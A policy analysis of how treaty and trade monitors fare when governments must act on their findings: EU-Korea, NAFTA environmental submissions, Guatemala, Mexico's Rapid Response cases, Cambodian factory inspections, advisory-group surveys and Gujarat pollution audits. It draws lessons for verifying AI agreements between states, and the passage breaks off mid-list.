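Five cases from trade policy show whether governments act on a monitor's findings: a labour dispute between the EU and South Korea, public complaints to the North American environmental commission, a failed US case against Guatemala, US monitoring of labour rights in Mexico, and factory inspections in Cambodia. The cases are not a representative sample, because researchers tend to write about cases in which something happened. In most of them, the government also faced other pressure. They are better evidence of the stage at which findings fail to lead to action than of how much a monitor achieves by itself.

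### South Korea: seven years from the first letter to a ruling

When the EU's trade agreement with South Korea took effect in 2011, Korea had not ratified four of the eight fundamental conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. Two concern forced labour, and the other two protect the rights to form unions and bargain collectively. In the agreement, both sides committed to respect the principles behind these rights and to make "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the conventions.

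The EU's Domestic Advisory Group adopted an opinion on Korean labour rights in 2013. The group relied on material from the ILO, the OECD and the International Monetary Fund, according to *Not That Assertive* (Nissen, 2022), a legal study of the dispute. Second-hand evidence was enough in this case because much of the complaint was about the wording of Korean laws, which anyone could read.

In 2014 the group sent its opinion to the EU's trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, with a letter asking for formal consultations with Korea. Some of its business members had been reluctant to write. De Gucht preferred informal talks. In 2016 the group wrote to his successor, Cecilia Malmström, in stronger language. It described the difficulties railway workers, truck drivers and Hyundai employees faced in organising, attached two reports by UN experts who had visited Korea, and warned that inaction could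 further erode confidence in EU trade policy.

Malmström also chose to continue informal talks and pointed to a joint project with Korea on gender discrimination as a basis for closer engagement. The chairs of the EU and Korean advisory groups replied that the project fell short of ILO standards. Nissen reports an allegation that the Commission put an investment agreement with Korea ahead of a firm position on labour rights.

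The Commission acted only after the European Parliament called for formal consultations in 2017. It requested them in December 2018, held them in Seoul the next month, and asked for a panel of experts in July 2019. The panel started work at the end of that year and should have reported by March 2020, but did not rule until 20 January 2021. Most of the delay came before the formal procedure began, while the Commission was deciding whether to use it. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung concludes that the advisory groups could not advance their complaints without the Parliament.

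The EU also narrowed its complaint before it reached the panel, dropping collective bargaining and the right to strike and saying the consultations had dealt with them satisfactorily. Nissen finds too little evidence for that, and argues that the EU also avoided mentioning public employees and the export industries, where it had leverage over Korean conglomerates that sell to consumers abroad.

Korea argued that the case was unrelated to trade and so fell outside the agreement. The panel disagreed and upheld three of the EU's four objections to Korea's main union law, as IISD's *The "trade-related" conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021) explains. The law excluded self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people from its definition of a worker, barred them from joining unions, and allowed only union members to become union officials. The panel rejected the fourth objection, to how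 Korea certifies new unions. It also found that Korea's efforts to ratify the conventions, though "less-than-optimal", were sufficient.

Korea only had to make its best efforts to follow the panel's recommendations, and the EU could not withdraw trade benefits if Korea failed to do so. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued on the day of the ruling that the EU needed that power, in a statement titled *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations*.

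### What Korea changed, and how much the dispute contributed

Korea had started to change its position before the panel ruled. Its representatives had long said that Korea must change its domestic law before ratifying the conventions. In May 2019, four months after the consultations in Seoul, the government announced that it would submit three of the four conventions to parliament. According to Moon's *Expert Panel*, the ruling party passed amendments to three union laws in 2020 and gave ratification as the reason. Parliament approved the three conventions after the ruling, and Korea ratified them in April 2021. It did not ratify the fourth, on the abolition of forced labour, which would conflict with Korean law on prison labour (Agence Europe's *Seoul ratifies three fundamental conventions of International Labour Organization*).

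*The EU-Korea Labour Dispute*, a journal article, attributes the ratifications and the changes to union law to the dispute. The dispute probably had some influence, since Korea gave up its old position soon after the EU opened formal proceedings. But Korea had already faced similar demands for about 25 years. It promised reforms when it joined the OECD, which monitored its labour law until 2007, and an ILO committee examined 13 Korean cases.

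Karen Curtis, an ILO official, told the EU advisory group in November 2021 that several factors had created the momentum for ratification and that the group had played an important part, according to the European Economic and Social Committee's *EU-Korea DAG follows the developments in South Korea subsequent to the Report*. A member of the EU group was more modest about its influence, telling Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung that "if many people knock on the door sooner or later it will open."

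Korea considers the panel's recommendations fully implemented, but the EU points out that ILO experts still want the law reviewed, according to the European Commission's *Individual information sheets on implementation of EU Trade Agreements* (2025). Korea had still not ratified the forced labour convention in March 2025. In November 2025 an ILO committee urged Korea to guarantee free collective bargaining for many public officials, The Korea Times (2025) reported. The EU had kept both bargaining and public employees out of its case.

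The dispute also strained relations between the two advisory groups, which normally meet once a year in a joint forum. At the 2018 forum they tried to agree on a text about the ILO conventions and two imprisoned Korean trade unionists, but the Korean employers walked out. The two chairs issued their own statement instead. The groups held no forum in 2019 or 2020. Nissen attributes this to these tensions, though the pandemic would have made a normal meeting difficult in 2020 anyway.

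The forum met again in 2021. In Seoul in 2024, the groups reviewed Korea's progress on the panel's recommendations and adopted joint conclusions (European Economic and Social Committee's *10th meeting of the EU-Korea Civil Society Forum*). They did the same in Brussels a year later (European Economic and Social Committee's *11th meeting of the EU-Korea Civil Society Forum*). The relationship broke down for about two years and then recovered, which is useful evidence on whether a monitor can take part in disputes and still work with the other side.

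### North America: how governments narrowed the investigations

The EU group had to persuade one reluctant institution on its own side, while complainants to the North American environmental commission need the votes of at least two of three governments, including the one they are accusing. By May 2021 the commission had received 100 submissions from the public and published 24 factual records.

Cases have taken much longer than the two and a half years expected under the commission's guidelines. In *Designed for Distrust*, Hester, a law professor who was briefly the chief lawyer for the commission's submissions unit, reports an average of four and a half years from submission to publication, with some cases taking more than seven. Hester says much of the delay apparently came from the Council of environment ministers, which was slow to vote.

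Through 2011, the ministers approved 19 of the Secretariat's requests to prepare a factual record and denied two, but they narrowed the scope of more than half of the investigations they approved.

The practice became a public controversy in November 2001, when the Council narrowed four investigations at once. Two concerned mining and logging in British Columbia, one the Oldman River, and one the killing of migratory birds by logging. In each case the Secretariat had proposed to examine an alleged widespread failure to enforce the law, but the Council told it to examine specific incidents instead. In the bird case, the Council allowed it to investigate only two incidents, which the complainants had mentioned in a footnote.

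The commission's public advisory committee asked for a review of these decisions, but the Council allowed one only after the Secretariat had finished the four records. The committee then commissioned *Issues Related to Articles 14 and 15 of the North American Agreement* (Parikh and Troell, 2003) to assess the damage. The three governments declined to be interviewed for it, saying that the consultation should represent the public's views, so their reasons for the decisions have to come from other sources.

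Hester gives three arguments for letting the Council narrow an inquiry. The 1994 agreement says the Council may "instruct" the Secretariat to prepare a record, and that power could include deciding what the record should cover. Governments also worry that a broad inquiry would intrude on their enforcement agencies' freedom to choose which cases to pursue. Finally, a complainant whose case the Council has narrowed can file again.

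Critics answer that the clause provides for a vote on whether to prepare a record, and that until 1998 the ministers voted only yes or no. Parikh and Troell thought the text neither granted nor denied the power explicitly, but concluded that the Council had violated the spirit of the agreement. They also found that the narrowed records could not deal with evidence of widespread failure or the cumulative damage such failure causes. A government may have a good reason not to prosecute one logging company, but it is much harder to explain why it never prosecutes any, and investigators limited to two incidents won't ask.

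The governments are right that a complaint about a whole industry could occupy a small staff for years. That would justify letting the Secretariat examine a sample, provided the Secretariat chose it. In an AI agreement, the equivalent danger is that State A accepts an inspection but limits it to one hall of one data centre.

Ecojustice, a Canadian legal group, complained that Canada was failing to apply its endangered species law to at least 197 species. In December 2010 the Council restricted the investigation to two of the allegations. Ecojustice withdrew its complaint the next month, saying the decision cast doubt on the whole process.

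Reforms in 2012 added deadlines and a promise that governments would explain any narrowing, but they did not end the practice. Of the six cases open in 2014, the Council dismissed four without a record, most of them by two votes to one, and restricted the other two. The public had also begun to lose interest, and submissions fell from an average of four and a half a year before 2008 to about two a year after 2011.

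It is unclear how much the published records changed in practice. Hester cites a case study of the Metales y Derivados record in which the legal scholar Tseming Yang found that greater transparency had failed to produce substantive environmental improvements. There are more encouraging cases outside the published records. In 2004, complainants withdrew a submission about the El Boludo mine because the operator had begun to deal with the environmental problem, though this doesn't prove that the complaint prompted the operator to act.

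Hester blames the decline on a change in the governments' interests. The procedure relied on each government to suspect the others of gaining a commercial advantage by neglecting their environmental laws, and therefore to vote to investigate. Once the three no longer felt harmed by each other's neglect, they had more reason to protect one another from scrutiny. Washington and Beijing are very suspicious of each other's AI programmes, so an AI monitor might avoid this problem. But two allies voting on an inspection of one of them might behave much as the environment ministers did.

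### Guatemala: a nine-year case that failed

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained to the US Department of Labor that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. They filed the complaint under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. An arbitration panel ruled against the United States in June 2017.

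The agreement had no standing body that regularly visited Guatemalan workplaces. Unions had to bring the first evidence, and the US government then had to build a case from events in another country. The legal test was also unusually demanding. Guatemala broke the agreement only if it failed to enforce its law "in a manner affecting trade", which the panel read to mean that the failure must give a competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the parties.

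The United States therefore had to prove that an employer had broken the law and that the state had done nothing, and also connect the violation to the company's competitive position. According to IISD, politicians and unions complained that the panel's reading made the labour commitments "unworkable". The panel in the Korean dispute later declined to impose such a test, because the EU agreement was worded differently.

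A standing monitor could have collected evidence sooner, and it might have seen payrolls and dismissal records that outsiders could not. But it would still have had to prove the effect on trade, so the case supports standing monitors less than its length suggests. It better illustrates why the definition of a breach matters. If an AI agreement made an undeclared training run a breach only where the run had endangered another state, State B could prove beyond doubt that the run took place and still lose because it could not prove the danger.

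A chapter on labour enforcement in Brookings (2026) describes how American negotiators and unions designed the USMCA, the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, to avoid a repeat of those nine years.

### Mexico: a finding about a whole country

The United States set up two very different ways to check Mexico's labour commitments. One is the Independent Mexico Labor Expert Board, a group of American appointees that reports to Congress on the country as a whole. On 6 October 2025, the board told Congress that Mexico had failed to meet several of its commitments to guarantee and support workers' rights (Asenso 2025, *U.S. labor panel*). It had raised concerns about Mexico's reforms before.

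The report arrived about three months before the end of the board's first term, and only a finding of non-compliance could extend that term. Even so, the finding is plausible. Brookings describes 2025 budget cuts at Mexican labour institutions and says undemocratic unions still hold power in most unionised workplaces.

The finding did not oblige the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to start a dispute over Mexico as a whole. In March 2026 Greer promised to enforce Mexico's labour obligations by using the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism "to the fullest extent". This mechanism, the second of the two systems, deals with one workplace at a time. It can correct how a mine or car plant treats its workers, but it can't address an underfunded labour court.

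### The Rapid Response record

After a Rapid Response petition passes the 30-day check on its evidence, the United States can ask Mexico for a review. Mexico then has 45 days to investigate and try to solve the problem, after which the two governments consult for ten days on a remedy. If they fail to agree, a panel of labour experts can examine the case. If the panel finds against the workplace, the United States can suspend tariff preferences for the workplace's goods or impose penalties on them. After repeated violations, it can refuse them entry.

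Brookings counts 42 cases so far. Mexico and the United States had concluded 32 of them by August 2025, and in 11 of those the workers gained a new union, a new or revised contract, or both. In some other cases, workers received back pay or were reinstated. The US government estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, out of more than five million in Mexican manufacturing.

The second case, at the General Motors plant in Silao, shows the procedure at its best. Workers at the plant, which employed 6,500 people, used it to secure a democratic vote on their union contract. They then formed an independent union and negotiated an 8.5% wage increase. Across the car industry, eight major contracts covering 21,348 workers raised wages by an average of 8.5%, while inflation was 5.5%.

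But threatening a company's exports works only if the company wants to stay in business. Workers at the VU Manufacturing plant filed two petitions and organised an independent union. The company, which had been close to bankruptcy before the first petition, shut the factory instead of bargaining.

The procedure may also help workers who never use it. Brookings suggests that fear of a case helps explain why an independent union succeeded at a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí, though such effects have been too small to show up in national wages. Mexico's domestic reforms also contributed to all these results. Without the new right to vote on contracts, the workers in Silao would have had much less to enforce. Unions had complained to the ILO in 2009, and American negotiators had demanded changes during talks on an earlier Pacific trade agreement, before Mexico rewrote its constitution and labour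 law between 2017 and 2019.

### The Camino Rojo mine

The Camino Rojo case went to a panel and shows how slow the procedure becomes when the governments disagree. Camino Rojo is a gold and silver mine in the Mexican state of Zacatecas, owned by the Canadian company Orla Mining. On 24 June 2024 the miners' union Los Mineros, which then represented the workers, complained that the company was helping a rival union replace it.

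The United States found the evidence credible and asked Mexico for a review. Mexico made only a limited finding that the mine had denied workers their rights, and the governments could not agree on a remedy. On 12 December 2024 the United States asked for a panel. The panel visited the mine on 16 and 17 December 2025 and held a hearing in Mexico City over the next two days. The governments published its ruling on 26 March 2026, 21 months after the petition.

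The panel found a "severe" denial of rights. According to the winning side's summary, USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds "Severe" Denial of Rights* (2026), the company had promoted its preferred union, and coercion and intimidation had pushed workers to leave Los Mineros. The panel also found that the company knew organised crime was active in the area and so had a greater responsibility to protect its workers. It judged the company's corrective measures insufficient given the climate of fear at the mine.

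It proposed a public apology, reinstatement and compensation for workers, extra security, and access to the mine for Los Mineros. The ruling is final, but the announcement mentions no trade penalty. The campaign against Los Mineros had already succeeded by the time the panel arrived, so any remedy has to reverse its effects as well as stop it.

The right to visit was useful here because the case was mainly about threats and favouritism, which monitors could not have found by reading published laws. It would have been more useful in the first months. A year's wait would be even worse in an AI case, because State A could use that time to finish its training run, move the chips and delete the machines' records.

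### Employers' objections and labour's replies

Mexico's government says it remains committed to the Rapid Response procedure, but it has started to demand more evidence from the United States and to ask that the procedure be used only as a last resort. Business groups in both countries object that a company may get little notice of the accusation against it, and that the United States can delay the final customs treatment of its goods before a panel has heard the case. They would prefer Mexican labour authorities to deal with the problem first.

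Unions reply that speed is the purpose of the procedure. A worker dismissed for organising cannot wait as long as the Guatemalan complainants did, and a company that knows it has years to respond can break a union in the meantime. In their favour, the 30-day test already filters out petitions without credible evidence, and Mexico gets the first chance to investigate.

Both sides have a reasonable case, but faster panel visits might settle part of the dispute. The Camino Rojo case went from petition to panel request in less than six months, but the panel did not visit for another year. If panels had to visit within weeks, companies could have more time to answer the first accusation and cases would still finish sooner.

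Labour-side critics also say the procedure covers too little. It excludes agriculture, and Brookings notes that it does not apply to workplaces in the United States or Canada, an imbalance that some reformers in both Mexico and the United States want to end.

### Cambodia: inspections with a reward

The Mexican procedure threatens a company with a penalty, while a 1999 textile agreement offered a reward to Cambodia as a whole. The United States offered to raise its import quota for Cambodia each year if working conditions in the country's garment factories substantially complied with Cambodian law and international labour standards. The ILO began inspecting factories in 2001, and American officials used its reports to decide how much extra quota to grant.

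The reward went to the whole industry, so one abusive factory could reduce its competitors' sales. The Cambodian government therefore let factories export under the quota only if they took part in the inspections. This gave inspectors regular access without anyone having to file a complaint first.

The quota system expired at the end of 2004, and the reward ended with it. Inspections continued under the name Better Factories Cambodia, but in 2006 the programme stopped naming factories that failed to correct violations. A 2012 study by Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown, Rajeev Dehejia and Raymond Robertson found that compliance then improved more slowly, although factories did not generally lose their earlier gains.

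The programme resumed public naming in 2014, and Robertson's *Lights On* (2020) found that the change increased compliance. Together, the two studies make a fairly good case for public naming, since they cover both its removal and its return. But they can't fully separate the effect of naming from the influence of foreign buyers. Factories that supplied reputation-conscious brands had another reason to comply, and the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh had made many of those brands more careful just before naming resumed.

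### Delay, access and consequences

| Case | Time from complaint to finding | Access to the site | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and South Korea | About seven years from the advisory group's first letter | Not needed for the claims about the wording of the law | No sanctions available; Korea amended union laws and ratified three conventions |
| North American environmental commission | Four and a half years on average | No right of entry | A published record without a ruling; little evidence of change |
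| Guatemala | Nine years | No standing monitor in the workplaces | The United States lost |
| Mexico, Labor Expert Board | Regular reports, no complaint needed | No right of entry | US officials must respond |
| Mexico, Camino Rojo mine | 21 months | Two-day visit, a year after the panel request | Proposed remedies; trade penalties possible |
| Cambodia | Regular inspections, no complaint needed | Regular factory visits | Larger quotas until the end of 2004; public naming in some years |

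The long delays came at different stages, so a deadline on any one stage would not have shortened the others. The European Commission hesitated to start a case, and the North American ministers were slow to vote on an investigation. At Camino Rojo the governments acted fairly quickly, but there was a long wait after the request for a panel. Cambodia avoided most of these delays because inspectors were visiting the factories before anyone made an accusation. An AI monitor whose inspectors regularly visited large data centres would have the same advantage over one that had to assemble a team after each suspicion.

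Korea changed its laws although the EU could not punish it, while the General Motors workers in Silao were backed by the threat of trade penalties. Sanctions may still be needed, because Korea took years to act and has still not satisfied the EU. But both cases suggest that a finding has more effect when people inside the country already want the same change, as Korean and Mexican unions did. If a monitor reported a secret military training run, there would probably be no such group, or at least none that could speak openly.

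In the cases where a government or an employer gave way, the other side also controlled access to a large market. The EU was Korea's third largest export market, and Mexican and Cambodian factories depended heavily on American buyers. The United States and China are far more evenly matched, and either could retaliate against an unwelcome finding with its own trade measures. None of these cases involved a state with that much power to retaliate.

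## What members of trade advisory groups say about their influence

Most advisory groups never see a dispute, so their members' ordinary experience is a better guide to a monitor's normal year than the famous cases are. In June and July 2020, Deborah Martens, Diana Potjomkina and Jan Orbie of Ghent University surveyed members of Domestic Advisory Groups in the EU and its partner countries. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published their study that November.

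The researchers sent 94 invitations to members of the EU's groups and received 50 answers, a response rate of 53 per cent. In the partner countries they sent 190 and received 74, or 39 per cent. They also held 18 interviews, six for each of the agreements with Georgia, Peru and South Korea.

### Can they meet, talk, oversee and influence?

The study places the groups on a four-step scale. Groups on the lowest step can meet, which may only make the agreement look respectable. Members of groups on the second step can talk, exchanging information with one another and with officials. Groups on the third step can oversee the agreement by assessing how governments carry it out, and governments take their assessments seriously. Groups on the top step can influence policy, because governments involve them in decisions or change a policy on their advice.

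Most groups could meet, typically twice a year for a few hours. The EU's groups have a secretariat at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), but most groups elsewhere have none, and their chairs do much of the work unpaid. Members communicated fairly well with each other but had much less contact with governments. In the EU's groups, 57 per cent (24 of 42) disagreed that they had enough interaction with the European Commission. In the partner countries, 80 per cent (47 of 59) disagreed that they had enough interaction with their own government.

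The biggest gap between hope and practice was at the third step. Both sets of respondents ranked monitoring first among eight purposes the groups should serve. When they ranked the purposes the groups served in practice, it came sixth in the EU and fourth elsewhere. Few thought a lack of expertise was the cause, and the answers on follow-up and money were much worse:

| What respondents said | EU groups | Partner countries' groups |
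|---|---|---|
| There is no procedure for the government to follow up on advice | 68% (25 of 37) | 81% (43 of 53) |
| The government does not follow up on advice | 63% (24 of 38) | 82% (45 of 55) |
| Lack of research money harms monitoring | 44% (19 of 43) | 62% (38 of 61) |
| The group has had an effect on decisions | 5% (2 of 43) | 8% (5 of 65) |

The first two rows report what governments do and the third reports what harms the groups' work, so they don't show that poor follow-up by governments does more damage than lack of money. When the researchers asked whether poor follow-up harmed the groups' work, 48 per cent of members said yes in both the EU and the partner countries. EU members therefore saw the two problems as about equally harmful, while members in the partner countries blamed lack of money more often.

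Respondents could also choose up to three changes that would increase their impact. Among EU members, the most common choice was the power to start a dispute, with 40 per cent (17 of 43), while 16 chose better follow-up by the Commission. In the partner countries, the most common choice was more accountability from their own government, with 38 per cent (24 of 64).

### Why business members were more satisfied

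In both the EU and the partner countries, business members were happier than unions and campaign groups with how their advisory groups worked, how they monitored and what they achieved. But only 12 EU respondents and nine partner-country respondents came from business, so one changed answer would move the EU business figure by about eight percentage points and the partner-country figure by about eleven.

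The study does not test why they differed, but the interviews suggest that business associations lose very little if officials ignore the advisory group, because they often have other ways to reach a minister. A Peruvian interviewee said that companies had direct access to the government and that the other members did not sit at the table as equals.

The other reason is that many employers oppose what the unions want to enforce. Labour rights dominate much of the groups' agenda. In Georgia, the joint conclusions with the EU group had to carry a disclaimer listing the points that Georgian business members rejected, and in 2018 employers from Colombia and Ecuador refused to sign a joint statement at all. An employer who voted against a recommendation may be content when the government doesn't act on it.

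Members' satisfaction may be a poor measure of how well a monitor works. AI developers with seats on an advisory panel might rate it highly because it never caused them any trouble.

### Korea and Peru: governments that chose the members

In the EU's groups, 87 per cent (39 of 45) said their group worked independently of government, compared with 58 per cent (37 of 64) in the partner countries. Korea and Peru show two ways a government can weaken a group without interfering with its reports.

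The Korean government influenced its advisory group by selecting who sat on it. There is no open call for members. The labour and environment ministries ask organisations they consider relevant to nominate people, and the responsible ministry picks the "public interest" members, academics and researchers who made up almost half the group in 2020. The government at first left out the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's most important unions. The EU's groups recalled in a joint paper, *Strengthening and Improving the Functioning of EU Trade Domestic Advisory Groups* (2021), that a main labour federation and a business federation got into the Korean group only after strong pressure from the Commission and the EU group. According to one Korean member, officials stay for whole meetings to monitor what people say. The group had never tried to issue a statement in its own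 name.

Peru's trade agreement with the EU does not require advisory group members to be independent, and it lets a government use existing bodies as its advisory group. Peru first named nine. In 2017 unions and campaign groups set up a "shadow" group, which the government refused to recognise, and raised the problem with the European Commission. The Commission put pressure on Peru, which cut the nine bodies to two, a climate commission and a labour council. Government representatives lead both. The two bodies almost never have enough members present to take a decision, and most of their members do not know that they are supposed to monitor a trade agreement. In 2019 only the climate commission discussed the agreement, at one meeting.

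The shadow group did the monitoring with donors' money. A coalition of Peruvian and European organisations also complained to the Commission in 2017 about Peru's labour and environmental record. The Commission sent a fact-finding mission, and Peru began to answer the shadow group's letters. In 2019 the Commission announced an agreement with Peru on how to improve. This disappointed the complainants, who thought the violations were continuing. Some members of the shadow group were unsure whether they wanted recognition, because it might bring them under the government's control.

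Peru's method is harder to prevent because the government could point to an official body and say it had complied with the agreement. An AI treaty that asked each party to name a domestic advisory panel would need to require that the panel be separate and independent, and that unions, universities and companies be allowed to choose their own representatives.

### How much weight the survey can bear

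Members chose whether to answer, and it is hard to know which way that biases the results. Angry members had a reason to take part, but those who had given up on their group may not have bothered. The bias is obvious in Peru, where eight respondents came from the shadow group and one from the official bodies. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung also has an interest in the subject, since it helped develop the questionnaire and sits on three of the EU's groups.

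The percentages exclude blank and "don't know" answers. Only 37 of the 50 EU respondents gave a view on whether a follow-up procedure existed. The 25 who said there was none are 68 per cent of those 37, but half of all 50.

The most striking figures in the table, the 5 and 8 per cent for effect on decisions, are also the weakest evidence. They reflect what members believed about their influence, and a group that gets no answer can't easily find out whether its advice changed anything. Georgia's 2020 labour reforms overlapped considerably with what the EU and Georgian groups had recommended, but the International Labour Organization and others had pressed for the same changes, and nobody could separate out the groups' contribution. The survey also took place before the Korean dispute led to a ruling and ratifications.

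The researchers also did not study similar agreements without advisory groups for comparison, and they did not compare one agreement with another because each had too few respondents. The answers about procedures are more reliable, because a member is better placed to know whether a procedure exists than whether a minister changed their mind. But some EU members disagreed with their colleagues even about procedures.

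### The July 2026 meeting

All 15 of the EU's groups met on 2 July 2026, according to the EESC's *All DAGs meeting* (2026). By then they had considerably more to do, as the EU was implementing 45 trade agreements with about 80 countries, and newer groups, like those under the EU-UK agreement, advise on the whole text of their agreements. The EESC's summary of the meeting (2026) records that Tanja Buzek, who coordinates the groups for the EESC, supported the wider mandates but warned that they would need much more institutional support.

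Commission officials told the meeting that the main limit was now people rather than money. More agreements mean more meetings for the Commission's staff, the secretariat and members who sit on several groups while doing other jobs. The EU has already merged its groups for Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia.

A wide mandate also does not give a group control of the agenda. In June 2025 Mike Clancy, who chairs the British group under the EU-UK agreement, called for the Commission to be more ambitious about the agenda for the two sides' joint forum, according to minutes of the UK TCA Domestic Advisory Group (2025). He complained that the agenda went no further than the agreement. The Commission could reasonably reply that the forum exists to discuss the agreement.

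The meeting also reviewed the Single Entry Point, the Commission's complaints channel, which had received more than 200 complaints in its first five years. Only a handful concerned labour or the environment. Participants did not think this meant there were few problems. A complainant has to collect evidence from local unions, campaign groups and universities, often in countries where reliable public data is scarce. Several participants argued that complaints about the systematic suppression of unions cannot always meet the standard of proof used for commercial trade barriers.

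The Commission now talks informally with complainants before they file, which participants said had improved the quality of complaints. It also offers to train the groups to use the channel. Both should help with drafting, but neither gives a complainant access to a factory. An AI complaints channel would also favour complaints that outsiders can prove. Outsiders can prove very little about a hidden training run, so a lack of complaints would not be evidence that State A had declared all its runs.

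### The Commission's account and the critics'

Sofia Muñoz Albarrán, a director in the European Commission's trade department, described a relationship of trust with the groups and said their evidence increasingly contributes to talks with partner countries and to enforcement. The Commission's *The power of trade partnerships* (2022) justified relying on such talks by arguing that cooperation gives both sides ownership of the commitments and wins wider support from employers, unions and local communities. It kept trade sanctions as a last resort for specific cases. That year the Commission also promised to provide resources for the EU's groups and to follow set timelines "as general rule" when handling sustainability complaints.

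If Muñoz Albarrán is right, some of the groups' influence happens in private talks that members never see, and the survey's figures understate it. Some of the 2020 answers support the Commission. In the EU's groups, 69 per cent (31 of 45) thought the Commission's presence at meetings helped, and one interviewee said it could not be accused of not listening. But the summary of the 2026 meeting doesn't count the recommendations that changed a decision, so there is little to check the claim against.

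The critics' main request had also hardly changed in six years. The union federation industriAll Europe lists stronger follow-up to recommendations among the ideas at the meeting, and the EESC asks in its summary for systematic feedback on recommendations. The EESC is otherwise very positive and says the groups no longer need to demonstrate their value, but it is not a neutral judge, because it runs their secretariat and has members on them. The meeting was also for the EU's own groups, while the harshest answers in 2020 came from the partner countries.

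### A duty to answer in writing

One simple remedy that follows from the survey is that governments should have to answer a group's recommendations in writing by a deadline. The EESC's *The role of Domestic Advisory Groups* (2019) recommended that the committees running each agreement should have to respond to the groups "within a reasonable timeframe". The Ghent researchers proposed that governments acknowledge and consider each contribution and reply "in a timely manner", without having to accept it. In *Strengthening and Improving the Functioning of EU Trade Domestic Advisory Groups*, the groups asked for formal answers, and for reasons whenever a government rejects their advice.

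None of these proposals gives a number of days. An official could consider it "reasonable" to wait until the next annual meeting, but a training run would be over by then. An AI agreement would need a fixed period, like the one in US labour law.

An AI agreement should define what counts as an answer to the monitoring body's recommendations. In the Korean case, one member of the EU advisory group said the group sent the Commission a letter and got a letter back. Another said the replies did not address the group's main concerns. A useful rule would require the government to accept or reject each recommendation, give its reasons, and publish the reply unless it contained secrets.

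The rule would take up government staff time, which the Commission says is already short, so a monitor might have to limit itself to a few formal recommendations a year. A harder objection to answer is that officials may learn to write replies that commit them to nothing. Even those replies would help a little, since a monitor could publish them beside its evidence, and researchers could at last count how often governments accept advice.

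There is no good evidence yet that a duty to reply makes governments change course. The EU's agreement with Canada already requires the two sides to respond to each other, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. That agreement would have been a good test, but only ten members of the EU group and eight from the Canadian groups answered the survey, too few to compare with the other respondents.

The duty to reply on time would also not address the partner countries' most common complaint about monitoring, which is the lack of money for research. If State A replied on time that its data centre had only been serving customers, it would have met its obligation, but the monitor would still have to pay inspectors to check whether this was true.

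## Experiments and audit data on monitors paid by those they watch

A monitor that checks State A's account of its data centre needs money for inspectors, and whoever provides it may not want an honest answer. Economists have studied this problem mainly among companies, because they commonly choose and pay their own auditors. The main evidence comes from industrial pollution in India, American bond ratings, and factories that supply foreign brands. None of it comes from a treaty body, which limits how far it applies to states.

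### When a monitor would hide a breach

Suppose a monitor that cares only about money has found a breach. In this example, with invented figures, reporting the breach gives it a 50 per cent chance of losing work worth $10 million from its payer, an expected loss of $5 million. Hiding the breach gives it a 5 per cent chance of being caught and facing a $20 million penalty, an expected loss of $1 million. The monitor therefore hides the breach.

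In general, a monitor paid by those it watches reports a breach only if p × L is smaller than q × F, where p is the chance of losing the payer's money by reporting, L is the amount it would lose, q is the chance that it is caught hiding the breach, and F is the penalty for hiding it.

Either pooled payment or back-checks can reverse the choice. Under pooled payment, all the parties pay into a common fund, which makes it harder for any one of them to punish the monitor. In back-checks, someone else repeats a random share of the monitor's inspections.

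| Arrangement | Expected loss from reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party pays the monitor directly | 50% of $10m = $5m | 5% of $20m = $1m | Hide |
| Pooled payment cuts the chance of losing the money to 5% | 5% of $10m = $0.5m | 5% of $20m = $1m | Report |
| Back-checks raise the chance of discovery to 30% | 50% of $10m = $5m | 30% of $20m = $6m | Report |

A weak reform may achieve nothing on its own. Back-checks that raised the chance of discovery to 20 per cent would quadruple the expected cost of hiding a breach, to $4 million, but the monitor would still hide it. Pooling that cut the chance of losing the money to 30 per cent would also fail alone, because the expected loss from reporting would be $3 million and the expected cost of hiding only $1 million. The two reforms would work together, because the $3 million expected loss from reporting would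 be less than the $4 million expected cost of hiding.

Real inspectors also have consciences, and some would report a breach even if it hurt them. The model is more useful for predicting what happens to a group of monitors over several years, when those who won't hide breaches may lose their clients.

### What a clean report is worth

Hidden breaches also make the monitor's other reports less useful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 100 parties cheat. An honest monitor catches 80 per cent of them, or 16, and never accuses anyone falsely. It gives clean reports to the 80 honest parties and the four cheats it missed. The chance that a party with a clean report is a cheat is 4 in 84, or about 5 per cent, down from 20 per cent before the inspection.

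If the monitor suppresses 70 per cent of what it catches, about 11 more cheats receive clean reports. About 15 of 95 clean reports are then wrong, so suspicion of a party with a clean report stays at about 16 per cent. The inspections cost as much as before but provide little reassurance.

Paying the monitor this way also hurts the parties that kept the agreement. If State A had declared all its training runs, it would want State B to believe the monitor's clean report, but State B would have little reason to. Governments that intend to comply therefore have a selfish reason to want a monitor that can accuse them without losing its funding.

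### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best test of these ideas took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Existing safeguards required the Board to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to disqualify auditors for false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

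But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the scheme, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, auditors probably skipped many of the measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the study's funders, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit work because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

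The same economists describe their experiment in a journal article, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the Board in 2009 and 2010 and studied 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of the plants under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
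- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a small profit.
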